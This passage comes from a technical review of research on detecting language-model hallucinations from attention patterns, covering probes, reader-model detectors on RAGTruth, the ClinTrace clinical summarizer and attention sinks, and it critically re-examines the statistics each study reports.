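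Van Dijk also compared which heads the L1 penalty had kept. No head, identified by its layer and number within the layer, was kept in all three models. This is weak evidence about whether the models work differently, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect the sixth head of layer 17 in Llama to do the same job as the sixth head of layer 17 in Mistral.

Comparing datasets within one model is more informative. The L1 penalty kept no head on all four datasets, although it kept one in Mistral's last layer on three. But an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several similar heads and drop the rest, so the selection can change when the underlying signal hasn't. This would fit van Dijk's finding that removing individual selected heads made little difference, while removing whole groups of layers, especially middle layers, reduced performance. Ostmeier and colleagues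 also found that middle layers contribute most.

### Prediction before the answer

In both studies, attention predicted correctness to some extent before the model had written anything. Ostmeier and colleagues trained probes on attention from only the tokens of the question and any supplied text, and reached an average AUROC of 0.74. Probes on the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token, reached 0.63. In an experiment by van Dijk, attention over the prompt alone gave 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the answer alone and 0.82 for both together.

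These results show that some of the signal doesn't depend on what the model goes on to write, but not that the model has recognized a gap in its own knowledge. Obscure names and complicated wording make a question harder for most models, and both could affect how attention spreads over it. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that such features have inflated some earlier results that researchers took as evidence of self-awareness. One could test whether attention in one model predicts another model's mistakes as well as its own. If it does, the probe is mostly measuring how hard the question is.

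Prediction from the question also works much worse when the answer is in a supplied text. The probes of Ostmeier and colleagues reached 0.79 on both TriviaQA and MedMCQA, but only 0.60 on HotpotQA, whose passages contain the answer. Most of those passages are distractors, so an average over all their tokens mainly reflects text that the answer doesn't need. After the model had answered, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B reached about 0.85 on HotpotQA. The spread of attention while the model reads therefore predicts poorly for answers that should rest on a document, and most of the useful information comes from the answer itself.

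### Whether the findings conflict

The disagreement might come from the difference between averages and extremes. The difference between question and answer tokens doesn't explain it, because both main results come from answer tokens. Suppose each of 100 heads attends to a text of 100 tokens. In a correct answer, every head spreads its weight evenly over five tokens. In a wrong answer, 95 heads spread it evenly over ten tokens and the other five put it all on one. The average of 1 − Σ*w*ⱼ² is then 0.80 for the correct answer and 0.86 for the wrong one, so attention is broader on average in the wrong answer, as Ostmeier and colleagues predict. But the 99th percentile of divergence is also higher in the wrong answer, at 4.6 compared with 3.0, as van Dijk found.

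Answer length could also produce both results. Extra tokens make most heads look broader, but they make a head that stays fixed on one token look narrower when measured by divergence. If wrong answers tend to be longer, an average over all heads could show broader attention while the top percentiles show greater concentration, even if correct and wrong answers of the same length didn't differ. Comparing the two measures on the same answers, matched for length, would test this.

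The direct conflict is also limited to some models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain average reported by Ostmeier and colleagues shows almost no direction, so there is little for another study to contradict. On the Qwen3 models it shows a clear direction, but van Dijk's Qwen3-4B answered the trivia questions in at most 32 tokens and may behave differently from a model that reasons at length first. Van Dijk leaves finding a method without a probe to future work, and so gives no corresponding figure for the plain average of divergence.

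A third study makes the differences between models harder to understand. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) compared each head's attention on hallucinated and other answers in four models, using GPT-4 to label the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was more diffuse in hallucinated answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, the entropy of attention did not change noticeably, but in most heads tokens attended more to themselves when the answer was hallucinated. Ostmeier and colleagues found almost the reverse for the two models that both studies tested, with a clear difference in Qwen3-32B and hardly any in Llama-3.1-8B.

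The measures may be partly responsible. Jalilifard and colleagues use the joint entropy of a head's whole table of attention weights, which is the sum of two terms:

*H*(*U*, *V*) = *H*(*U*) + *H*(*V* | *U*)

The first term describes how the total weight is divided among the attending tokens, and the second is the average entropy of each token's attention. Each token's weights add up to about the same amount, so the first term is close to ln *T* and grows with the length of the text. Longer hallucinated answers would therefore have higher joint entropy even if the heads spread their attention no more widely at each step.

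Whether the model has a document also seems to matter. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) measured the entropy of attention from the last token of an answer, averaged over the heads of a layer, and assumed in advance that higher entropy indicates hallucination. With a supporting passage in the prompt, the AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.94 for three models. On three datasets without a passage, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.77. Aiersilan's explanation is the narrow-support hypothesis, that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer.

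However, the strong result came from the first layer, where each token's vector does not yet contain information from the rest of the text. A head there can find another copy of a word, but it can't recognize that a passage supports a claim. The answers also came from the HaluEval benchmark instead of the models themselves, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval are longer than correct ones. A short correct answer may end in a name that also occurs in the passage, while a longer false one may end in a full stop. Attention from the name could then be narrower than attention from the full stop, whether or not the passage supports the answer.

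## A detector that treats broad attention to a document as faithful reading

Aiersilan assumed that attention narrows when a passage supports the answer, whereas Singh and colleagues assume that it broadens, in line with the broad-support hypothesis. Their detector scores well on a widely used test, but it combines so many signals that its success is little evidence of whether this assumption is correct.

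### A second model rereads the answer

Most detectors that use internal values need access to the model that wrote the answer, so they can't be used with GPT-4 and other models that companies offer only as an online service. Singh and colleagues instead give the source, the question and the finished answer to a small open model, the reader. The reader processes the whole text once, without generating any text, while the detector records its attention weights and other internal values. *InterpDetect* (2025) had already used the small model Qwen3-0.6B in this way to evaluate answers by GPT-4.1 mini, and *CORTEX* (2026) uses an open reader to find the hallucinated tokens in a closed model's answer.

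Suppose GPT-4 answers "Scotland" when someone asks where the lighthouse keeper was born. The reader model receives the history, the question and the word "Scotland". One of its heads might put 0.7 of its attention on the history, nearly all of it on "MacDonald", while another puts 0.1 on the history and spreads it over both pages. These weights belong to the reader model, so they can't show which words GPT-4 relied on. Singh and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because hallucination is a mismatch between answer and source, and any model that reads the two together should react to it. That may be good enough for a detector, but the broad-support hypothesis then becomes a claim about how another model reads the answer rather than what the answer depends on.

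Two of the eighteen signals measure how the reader attends to the source, and the paper gives no formula for either. The source-attention signal has one value for each head. This value is presumably the head's source share, because a related signal adds up the weights on all source tokens. The entropy signal measures how widely each head spreads its attention. It is unclear whether Singh and colleagues first rescale the source weights to sum to 1. If they don't, the entropy signal also depends on the source share. The remaining signals include the sizes of the reader's internal vectors, the probability the reader assigns to the answer, the length of the answer relative to the source, and the word overlap between the two.

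### Earlier measures of source use

The source-attention signal builds on the ratio that Chuang and colleagues calculate for each head:

ratio = *A*(context) / (*A*(context) + *A*(new))

*A*(context) and *A*(new) are the average weights per token of the supplied text and of the answer so far. Because these are averages, the ratio differs from source share. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a document of 1,000 tokens and 0.4 on the 20 tokens the model has written. The averages are 0.0006 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.03. If the answer grows to 100 tokens and the head divides its attention the same way, the ratio rises to 0.13.

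In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) added up the attention on the passage and left out the rest of the prompt. They trained detectors for Llama-2-7B on summaries and tested them on two sets of questions. Detectors using the sum reached AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.66, while those using the ratio reached 0.52 on both. When the detectors were trained on questions and tested on summaries, the sum was better by about 0.03.

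More attention to the source is not a good sign in every head. Chuang and colleagues' probe gave some heads negative coefficients, so a higher ratio in those heads counted towards a hallucination. They trained one probe on only the ten heads with the most positive coefficients and another on only the ten with the most negative. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, these probes scored 0.65 and 0.60, compared with 0.71 for the ten largest coefficients of either sign and 0.85 for all heads. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep an answer consistent with itself, and so need to attend to what the model has already written. As the previous section explained, a coefficient's sign doesn't always show how that head alone relates to hallucination, but the result is at least a reason not to apply one rule about source attention to every head.

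*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), the other forerunner, describes a detector that compares the model's use of the document with its use of knowledge from training. For each answer token and each head, the detector takes the tenth of the document's tokens that receive the most attention and averages their last-layer vectors. The external context score is the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's vector. It is high when the words that a head attends to are close in meaning to what the model is writing. The parametric knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward block changes the probabilities for the next word, calculated from the vectors before and after the block. The detector adds up the knowledge scores of selected layers and subtracts the context scores of selected heads, each with its own coefficient.

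In Llama-2-7B, the average context score was higher for truthful responses in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. Singh and colleagues describe their source-attention signal as a version of this score, but the two measure different things, because the context score uses attention only to rank the tokens. A head that puts 0.8 of its attention on the document gets the same score as one that puts 0.01 on it if the same tokens rank highest in both. For the same reason, the score doesn't show how widely attention spreads.

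A head can also have a low context score even when it attends to the right passage. Sun and colleagues split the documents behind hallucinated responses into passages and asked GPT-4o whether the passage that received the most attention was relevant to the error. It was in 77.5% of cases, and they conclude that the model usually attends to the right passage but loses the information later. They give no figure for passages chosen at random, so it is hard to judge whether 77.5% is high. It is also unclear what the right passage would be for an invented detail such as MacDonald's birthplace. If the conclusion holds, many hallucinations happen while attention to the source looks normal, and measuring source share or entropy in the model that wrote the answer would not reveal them.

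### Results on RAGTruth

Singh and colleagues trained their classifiers on 72,135 examples from five collections. They tried seven readers from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Pythia and LLaMA-3 families, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The main test uses one of the five collections, *RAGTruth*, for which Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models 2,965 inputs and collected 17,790 responses. The models had to answer everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarize news articles, or describe a restaurant or bar from a table of data and a few reviews. Two annotators marked every stretch of each response that the input didn't support, including details that may well be true. So the labels record whether an answer is supported, which is what the broad-support hypothesis is about.

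With classifiers trained only on RAGTruth, the best AUROC for each reader was between 0.814 and 0.837. Singh and colleagues compare these scores with 0.73 and 0.75 for the two versions of the detector by Sun and colleagues. But those two figures are only for responses by Llama-2-7B, and the earlier detector reached 0.82 on responses by Llama-2-13B.

Responses by a single model are also a harder test than a mixture of responses by six, because the six models hallucinate at very different rates. GPT-4 hallucinated in 5% of its answers to questions, while Llama-2-13B hallucinated in 95% of its descriptions of businesses. The counts that Niu and colleagues published imply that a detector would reach an AUROC of 0.84 over the whole collection if it ranked each response only by the hallucination rate for its combination of model and task. Ranking by the rate for the task alone would give 0.68.

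The reader isn't given the task or the model, but the task is obvious from the format of the source, and the length and style of a response are hints to which model wrote it. Singh and colleagues respond to this kind of worry with a breakdown by model, in which their two best readers score between 0.81 and 0.85 for each of the six models. However, their processed data didn't record which model wrote which response, and their limitations section says the six groups are "synthetic groupings" of 377 rows each. The breakdown therefore can't show how the detector performs on any one model's responses.

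The split between training and test data may also have helped. According to *LUMINA* (2025), RAGTruth has 15,090 training examples and 2,700 test examples. Singh and colleagues used 15,090 rows, apparently the official training set, and held out 15% of them for testing. Each source has six responses, so unless they kept all six together, which the paper doesn't mention, almost every source in the test data also appeared in the training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors based on internal values tend to rely on cues specific to a dataset or task, and that Sun and colleagues' detector needed separate tuning for each dataset.

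Singh and colleagues were most struck by how little the seven readers differed, although the largest has eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest. They conclude that the task's difficulty limits the detector more than the reader's size does. The readers may also differ little because some signals hardly depend on them. Word overlap and relative length come from the text itself, and another signal is the score from HHEM-2.1, a separate hallucination detector from Vectara. The paper doesn't report results without that score.

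### Feature importance

The main evidence that attention matters in this detector comes from a random forest, one of the four classifiers the detector combines. A random forest consists of many decision trees, which sort examples by a series of questions, such as whether the entropy of a certain head is above 2.3. The usual measure of a feature's importance adds up how much each question that uses the feature improves the sorting. Source attention accounted for about 50% of the total importance, and source attention and entropy together for over 88% with all seven readers.

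Importance has no sign, so a split on entropy at 2.3 gets the same score whether the answers above that value are mostly hallucinated or mostly faithful. A tree can also use the same head in opposite ways in different branches. The 88% is therefore consistent with faithful reading being broad, narrow, or broad in some heads and narrow in others.

An 88% share may not be high, because these two signals account for most of the features. The length of the feature list implies that the detector stores one source-attention value and one entropy value for every head. For LLaMA-3-8B, that makes 2,048 of the 2,135 features, or 96%. For Gemma-2-2B, which has the fewest heads, it is 85%. If every feature were equally important, the two signals would together have between 85% and 96% of the total importance. The other signals may well be more useful per feature. HHEM-2.1, for example, contributes only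 one number.

The figure also doesn't show how much entropy contributes by itself. A forest divides credit between related features somewhat arbitrarily, so the roughly 38% left for entropy after subtracting 50% from 88% isn't a reliable measure. If a head has low entropy mainly when it ignores the source, a tree can split on either entropy or source share and sort the examples almost equally well. Retraining the detector without entropy and measuring the drop in AUROC would show what entropy adds, but Singh and colleagues don't report this experiment. In the speech models of Waldendorf and colleagues, adding entropy and two other values to source share barely improved detection in transcripts.

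### Weighted and unweighted source attention

Singh and colleagues also combine the source attention of all heads into a single score, which they call Attention Head Importance:

score = sign · Σₖ *u*ₖ*s*ₖ

Here *s*ₖ is the source attention of head *k*. Its weight *u*ₖ is proportional to the gap between the head's averages for faithful and hallucinated answers, divided by the head's standard deviation. The gap is an absolute value, so all the weights are positive, and the sign in front applies to the whole sum. On RAGTruth's validation data, this score's AUROC exceeded that of the plain mean over heads by 0.43 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.52 for Pythia-1.4B, with the other readers in between.

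An AUROC can't exceed 1, so with gains this large, the plain mean can't have scored above 0.48 for Pythia, which is worse than guessing. A single score probably didn't beat the complete detector either, in which case the plain mean scored at most about 0.30 for Pythia and 0.39 for LLaMA-3-8B.

The simplest explanation for such low figures is that Singh and colleagues ranked answers by their raw source attention, as if more attention meant hallucination, when hallucinated answers had less. The weighted score has a sign to correct for this, and the plain mean doesn't. Correcting the sign would produce the whole gain by itself. Reversing an AUROC of 0.24 gives 0.76, a gain of 0.52, and reversing 0.285 gives 0.715, a gain of 0.43. Both reversed values are believable for one signal in a detector that reaches 0.82.

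The plain mean may instead have been ranked in the expected direction, with hallucinated answers receiving more source attention on average. Positive weights could then reverse the result only by emphasizing heads that behave differently from the average. This is possible, but a missing sign is more likely to produce such similar gains in all seven readers. If the sign was missing, the plain mean is a fairly good measure and choosing the right heads adds little. Otherwise, source attention is misleading unless one knows which heads to trust. The gain isn't evidence about entropy in either case, because the score contains only source attention.

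### Longer documents

Singh and colleagues also tested their detector on LLM-AggreFact, which they had not used for training. *MiniCheck* (2024) created this collection by combining ten existing datasets of single sentences that people had checked against documents. The detector's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.77. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on supported and unsupported sentences, was between 67% and 70%. The best model in *MiniCheck*, which has 770 million parameters and was built to check claims against documents, reached 74.7%.

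Several signals changed direction on LLM-AggreFact. For Pythia-1.4B, the only reader for which the paper plots every signal, entropy and word overlap reversed most. These reversals are the paper's most direct evidence against a fixed rule. Broad attention went with supported text in either the original test data or LLM-AggreFact, and with unsupported text in the other, so the rule that faithful reading is broad fails on one of the two collections.

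Singh and colleagues attribute the reversal to document length. They cut sources off after 1,200 characters in training, while those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. Longer documents do raise entropy, but this alone can't reverse a signal. AUROC depends only on how the sentences are ranked, and the ranking would stay the same if every entropy rose by the same amount.

The signal can reverse if document length is related to the labels. Suppose half the sentences belong to short documents, with entropies close to 4, and 10% of them are unsupported. The other half belong to long documents, with entropies close to 6, and 70% of them are unsupported. Within each half, every unsupported sentence has a lower entropy than every supported one. Low entropy then identifies unsupported sentences perfectly in each half, but the AUROC drops to 0.34 when the halves are pooled. LLM-AggreFact pools sentences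 about news articles, meetings, Wikipedia pages and search results, so document length and the rate of unsupported sentences could easily vary together. Results for each of the ten datasets would show whether they do, but the paper gives only pooled figures for the signals.

Cutting off the sources at 1,200 characters, or about 200 words, could also have distorted the training. Many of the news articles in RAGTruth are several times longer, so the evidence for a sentence in a summary may be in the part that was cut. The sentence would still be labeled "faithful", and the detector would learn to treat the reader's attention to a text that doesn't support the sentence as faithful reading.

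The ratio of source attention to entropy, which rises as attention narrows, did not reverse direction on longer documents with any of the seven readers. Singh and colleagues calculate it from averages over seven neighbouring layers, then subtract the part that a straight line can predict from source attention. The remainder should depend largely on entropy, with lower entropy giving higher values. Yet entropy itself did reverse, at least for Pythia. The paper doesn't report which direction the ratio kept, so its consistency alone doesn't support the narrow-support hypothesis. High values could have gone with hallucination in both collections.

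The choice of layers may also matter, because the layer where source attention best separated faithful from hallucinated answers varied widely with the task and the model reading the text. For descriptions of businesses, it was 12% of the way through LLaMA-3-8B and 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-0.5B. Averaging over seven layers could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same answers than averaging over all of them.

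### A test of entropy alone

A proper test of the broad-support hypothesis would rescale the source weights to sum to 1 and use their entropy alone. It would compare answers based on sources of the same length and show whether supported answers had higher or lower entropy than unsupported ones.

Matys and colleagues came fairly close to this by training one detector on the total attention to the passage and another on attention entropy. They didn't rescale the passage's attention weights, because that would remove the information about how much attention the passage receives. Instead, they added one extra value for all the attention outside the passage. Their entropy therefore depends on both how attention is spread within the passage and how much the passage receives. Their classifier also learns a separate coefficient for each head, so its AUROC doesn't show whether higher entropy goes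 with supported or unsupported answers.

RAGTruth contains most of what such a test needs. Its annotators marked the exact words that the source didn't support, so one could compare supported and unsupported stretches within the same response, keeping the source, the task and the model the same. The stretches would also have to come from similar positions in their responses, since Matys and colleagues note that attention to the passage falls as a response gets longer. It would help to count the heads in which supported stretches had the higher entropy, as Sun and colleagues did for their context score. If the count were close to 1,006 out of 1,024, a fixed rule would be reasonable for that model. If it were close to half, an average over all heads would hide most of the differences within individual heads.

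## Clinical summaries in which sharp attention marks supported text

Singh and colleagues treat broad attention to the source as a sign of faithful reading, but for clinical summaries, Yan and colleagues call concentrated attention "the operative signal" of support. Their system, ClinTrace, uses the summarizing model's attention and requires no training. It identifies the source sentences behind each generated sentence and flags generated sentences that seem poorly supported so a clinician can check them.

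### What the groundedness score measures

For each generated token *t*, ClinTrace averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, which leaves one weight *ā*ₜ(*i*) for each source token *i*. It then adds up these weights within each source sentence *S* and keeps the largest total:

*c*ₜ = max_S Σ_{i∈S} *ā*ₜ(*i*)

The groundedness score of a generated sentence summarizes the *c*ₜ of its tokens, for example by their mean or maximum.

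The value *c*ₜ equals the share of a token's attention that goes to the source multiplied by the fraction of that share that falls on the top sentence. If a token gives the source 0.04 of its attention and half of that goes to one sentence, *c*ₜ is 0.02. A token that gives the source 0.10, spread evenly over five sentences, has the same *c*ₜ, although its attention to the source is greater and less concentrated. *c*ₜ also tends to be higher for long source sentences, because a sentence of 30 tokens collects three times as much attention as one of ten when every token gets the same weight.

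The published examples suggest that the score depends heavily on how much attention goes to the source. In one example, a sentence generated from a four-sentence chest X-ray report describes the position of an implanted port and scores 0.035. Each source sentence receives at most that much of the average attention, so the four together receive at most 0.14. A lower score for another generated sentence could mean that attention is more spread out within the report, or that even less of it goes to the report.

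ClinTrace takes the maximum separately for each token, so a sentence that draws one word from each of three findings can still score high. The score drops when a single word depends on several findings at once, as "91" does in the lighthouse history.

### Results for two models

Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace on 1,662 online conversations between doctors and patients, 257 of which included an image, and on 1,603 chest X-ray reports. For the X-rays, the model had to write the short "Impression" section from the detailed findings. They used two models, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has had further training on medical images and text.

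Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the generated sentences as supported, partially supported or unsupported. Yan and colleagues counted the last two labels as unfaithful, which made 38% of each model's labelled sentences unfaithful. The labels can't cover the whole output, since HuatuoGPT has only 3,000, fewer than one per summary.

The table gives the AUROC for six ways of combining the token scores. The last row is a baseline that measures how similar the generated sentence is to the closest source sentence, without using attention.

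| Score for the sentence | Qwen3-8B | HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.767 |
| Maximum | 0.586 | 0.727 |
| Median | 0.476 | 0.763 |
| Minimum | 0.451 | 0.752 |
| Standard deviation | 0.390 | 0.275 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.423 | 0.748 |
| Text similarity | 0.697 | 0.764 |

For HuatuoGPT, the mean works as well as text similarity, and the 20 sentences that each method scored lowest were all unfaithful. For Qwen3-8B, even the best of the four basic scores performs well below text similarity, although 15 of the 20 sentences it ranked lowest were unfaithful, compared with ten for text similarity. Yan and colleagues chose the best score for each model from these same results, which somewhat inflates the 0.586.

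Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the proportion of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. About 82% of the withheld sentences were therefore unfaithful, so they would be worth a clinician's review. But more than half of the unfaithful sentences would remain in the summaries. For Qwen3-8B, withholding any share of the output up to 60% raised the supported proportion only from 62% to 64 or 65%.

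A sentence's position in the summary may explain part of HuatuoGPT's result. In all four published examples, which come from Qwen3-8B, the score tends to fall over the course of the summary. Yan and colleagues think this happens because attention is diluted as the text grows. Invented reasoning also tends to come last. One summary ends by attributing a patient's infertility to a hormonal disorder that nobody in the conversation mentioned, and another ends by calling a cough a secondary symptom. A rule that always flagged the last sentence would have caught both. Comparing sentences at the same position would show how much the attention score adds beyond position.

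### The gap between the models

Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to medical training. In their account, HuatuoGPT has learned sharper attention to clinical content, while Qwen3-8B may spread its attention widely even when a sentence is well supported. But they compared only these two models, which also differ in other ways. A better test would compare HuatuoGPT with the model it was built from.

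Their averages don't fit the second half of the explanation well. When ClinTrace named the right source sentences, the mean score was 0.023 for Qwen3-8B and 0.021 for HuatuoGPT, so Qwen3-8B's peaks were no lower. When it named the wrong ones, the score was 0.020 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.006 for HuatuoGPT. HuatuoGPT's attention to the source therefore seems to drop sharply in these cases, while Qwen3-8B's hardly changes.

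The accompanying faithfulness rates look unreliable. Qwen3-8B's overall rate is 62%, which can't be an average of its rates with the right sources (58%) and the wrong ones (42%).

Formatting could also have widened the gap. In both X-ray examples, Qwen3-8B's output began with the header "IMPRESSION:", which Claude labelled as unsupported. The header scored 0.034 and 0.035, about as high as the best-supported sentence. If a third of Qwen3-8B's unfaithful sentences were headers that outranked every supported sentence, and the mean score otherwise worked as well as it does for HuatuoGPT, the AUROC would fall from 0.767 to 0.51, close to the reported 0.518. The paper doesn't report how common these headers are in either model's output, but recalculating without them would be easy.

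Attention is much better at locating the source of a sentence. ClinTrace's citations had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 88 to 97 for both models, measured against source sentences chosen by Claude. Asking the models to cite their own sources gave scores of 29 to 42. But a correct citation doesn't mean the sentence is supported. Even for HuatuoGPT, 37% of correctly cited sentences were unfaithful.

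### Uneven scores within a sentence

Yan and colleagues base their conclusion about concentration partly on the poor results for standard deviation. But this standard deviation measures how much the token scores differ within one generated sentence, not how attention spreads over the source. The results are also no longer poor once the ranking is reversed. HuatuoGPT's 0.275 becomes 0.725, and Qwen3-8B's 0.390 becomes 0.610, which is better than any other attention score for that model.

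The other rows suggest which direction is right. In Qwen3-8B, supported sentences tend to have a higher maximum and a slightly lower minimum than unfaithful ones, so their token scores should vary more. Supported sentences could show this pattern just by being longer, because more tokens give more chances of an extreme value. They could also show it if a few of their words depended strongly on the source while words like "the" and "of" depended on it very little. Averaging over the whole sentence would then dilute the signal, and it would be better to measure it on the content words.

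### Attention received and attention given

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, looked for unsupported words one token at a time. A second model rereads the source and the response, and their detector calculates three values for each response token in every attention head:

- The average attention that the token receives from later tokens. They multiply each weight by the position of the token that gives it, because a token late in the text has to divide its attention among more candidates.
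- The entropy of the attention it receives, which is low if only a few later tokens attend to it.
- The entropy of the attention it gives out, which is low if it draws on only a few earlier tokens.

The first two values describe how later words use a word, and only the third describes what the word itself depends on. An invented date might receive little attention because later text doesn't build on it, even if the model spread its attention widely when writing it.

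Ogasa and Arase expect hallucinated words to draw on a narrow set of tokens, which resembles the broad-support hypothesis. But they use only the attention within the response, so a low third value means that a word relies on few of the response's own words. That word could still be a well-supported number that the model copied from the source. It's also unclear whether they rescale the attention weights within the response, so the value may depend on the share of attention on the source too.

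They trained a small neural network on these values with the RAGTruth annotations. With Llama-3-8B as the reader, the F1 scores for finding unsupported tokens were as follows:

| Features | Question answering | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention received only | 54.6 | 54.2 | 40.5 |
| All three | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| All three, weighted by vector size | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
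| Llama-3-8B trained to mark the errors itself | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

The two entropies together add between one and two points. The gain in question answering may be larger, because the precision and recall reported for the first row give an F1 of 50.4 instead of 54.6. Ogasa and Arase didn't test the entropy of outgoing attention on its own. The trained network also doesn't show whether supported words have broader or narrower attention.

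### Nouns, numbers and connecting words

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TPA*, sort the evidence by part of speech. They reason that a word like "of" may harmlessly come from the model's knowledge of grammar, but a name that is based little on the document is suspicious.

Their method divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources. After each step inside the model, it converts the current vector into a probability for the token, and credits the step with the change. If an attention step raises the probability of "1871" from 0.02 to 0.12, attention gets 0.10. The changes add up exactly to the final probability:

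*P* = initial vector + Σ over layers (attention + feed-forward) + final normalization

The last term comes from rescaling the vector just before the output. The method then splits the attention part among the question, the retrieved document, the earlier words of the response and the latest token. These four parts and the three other terms make seven sources.

The total is exact, but the division of the attention part is less certain. The method first gives each head a share that grows with how much the head raises the token's score, then divides that share according to the head's attention weights. Every head gets a positive share, even one that lowers the score. If one head raises the score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the first gets 88% of the credit and the second gets 12%.

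Lu and colleagues average each of the seven values within 18 word classes in a response, such as nouns and numerals, and train a classifier on the resulting 126 numbers. The classifier's AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.79 and 0.91 for five models. Averaging over all tokens instead of by word class lowered F1 by two to five points on the four models for which they report this comparison. On a second collection, with only 100 responses per model, the drop was between 8 and 22 points.

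Some of this advantage may not come from attribution. When a response contains no words of a class, the method enters zeros for that class, so the classifier can tell which classes are present. This could help it recognize the task, and hallucination rates in RAGTruth differ greatly between tasks.

The most useful word classes also depended on the model. For both Llama-2 models, a low contribution from the document to nouns was an important sign of hallucination. For Llama-3-8B, the document's contribution to prepositions mattered most. The clearest contradiction was in numerals, where a large contribution from the final normalization pointed to hallucination in Llama-2-7B but to a faithful response in Llama-2-13B. These contributions measure how much of a word comes from the document, not whether it comes from one sentence or many, so they can't be used to decide between the two hypotheses.

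The reasoning-graph study found that hallucinated content words, like connecting words, draw mainly on nearby text, but its evidence is a handful of coloured example texts with no statistics. If the pattern holds more generally, it would matter for concentration, because a hallucinated name could have very sharp attention that falls on the words just before it instead of on the document.

To detect hallucinations, the study divides the source and the response into fragments and scores the links between them with relevance propagation. It averages relevance over the content words of the generated fragment but takes the maximum over those of each earlier fragment, because an average would hide a strong link to one word in a long sentence. A small language model then checks whether the linked fragments support the generated one. In one case, a response attributed instructions for making sesame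 milk to passage 2, but the strongest links were to passages 1 and 3 and to the response's own earlier text.

On responses by the larger Llama-2 model, F1 was highest when the judge saw the 15 fragments with the strongest links, and lower with an automatic cutoff that usually kept only one or two. Checking a claim seems to require more than one or two fragments, even when the scores are concentrated in one place.

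### Contradictions and additions

A model can contradict its source or add something the source doesn't mention. Attention might distinguish the two, since a contradiction concerns a passage the model could attend to. Ogasa and Arase report that in business descriptions, their detector found 65% of the tokens in obvious contradictions and 51% of those in obvious additions. The figures were 4% and 74% in question answering, and 16% and 47% in news summaries. In each task the detector did better on the more common kind, so these differences may reflect the number of training examples more than differences in attention.

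Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) divide hallucinations differently in *The Map of Misbelief*. Their "intrinsic" hallucinations include both contradictions of a supplied text and details added to it. Their "extrinsic" hallucinations are failures of the model's trained knowledge, such as describing something that doesn't exist. They tested for these without supplying a document. They find that attention averaged over the input detects the intrinsic kind best, while sampling ten answers and measuring how much their meanings differ works better for the extrinsic kind.

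Their score updates the model's confidence at each token:

*c*ₜ = α*p*ₜ + (1 − α)*a*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave the token, α is a constant, and *a*ₜ is the average attention weight over all input tokens. The final score averages −ln *c*ₜ over the answer. On passages that contradict themselves, this score reached an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.47 for the sampling method. The sampling method presumably does poorly because the model gives much the same wrong answer every time.

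The average *a*ₜ is the source share divided by the length of the input, so it is the same whether attention falls on one token or is spread over all of them. With 300 input tokens it can't exceed 0.0033, so the attention term almost disappears from the formula. Hajji and colleagues say that low attention values explain why averaging over the input gave nearly the same results as averaging over all earlier tokens.

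Without that term, the score should rank answers much as token probabilities alone do, but those reached only 0.50. The difference could come from answer length. If *c* for the first token is its probability, every later token adds −ln α to the total, and longer answers look less certain. With α at 0.5, this adds 0.35 to the score of a two-token answer and 0.66 for a 20-token answer. An older version of the score, which uses attention to the previous token instead of the input, had already reached 0.71. So the result is weak evidence that attention to the source is what detects contradictions.

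### Names, numbers and whole summaries

Sharp attention is most informative when a model copies a name or number. If attention falls sharply on "3 May 1871" in the lighthouse history as the model writes that date, the model probably copied it from there, and a reader can check the passage. The guess "Scotland" would fail this check because the history doesn't contain the word. But a copied answer can still be wrong. A model that said the lighthouse was first lit in 1964 could also have copied that year from the history, where it is the year the lamp became automatic.

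A clinical summary mostly consists of relations between findings, which are harder to trace to one place. In one of the X-ray reports, the fluid around the right lung has decreased and the fluid around the left is unchanged. Qwen3-8B summarized this as "Pleural effusions stable or decreased", which Claude labelled as only partially supported. Each word has a source, but the summary omits which lung improved. The sentence scored 0.022, the same as the fully supported sentence after it. If the model had left out the fluid altogether, there would have been no generated word to measure attention from.

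## Attention that collects on uninformative tokens

In the chest X-ray example, most of Qwen3-8B's attention went to tokens outside the source. Some went to the instructions and the summary itself, but in many models the largest share goes to the first token, whatever the text is about. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the marker that opens the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head that attends mostly to a sink looks sharply focused but takes in almost nothing from the source.

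### Why sinks form

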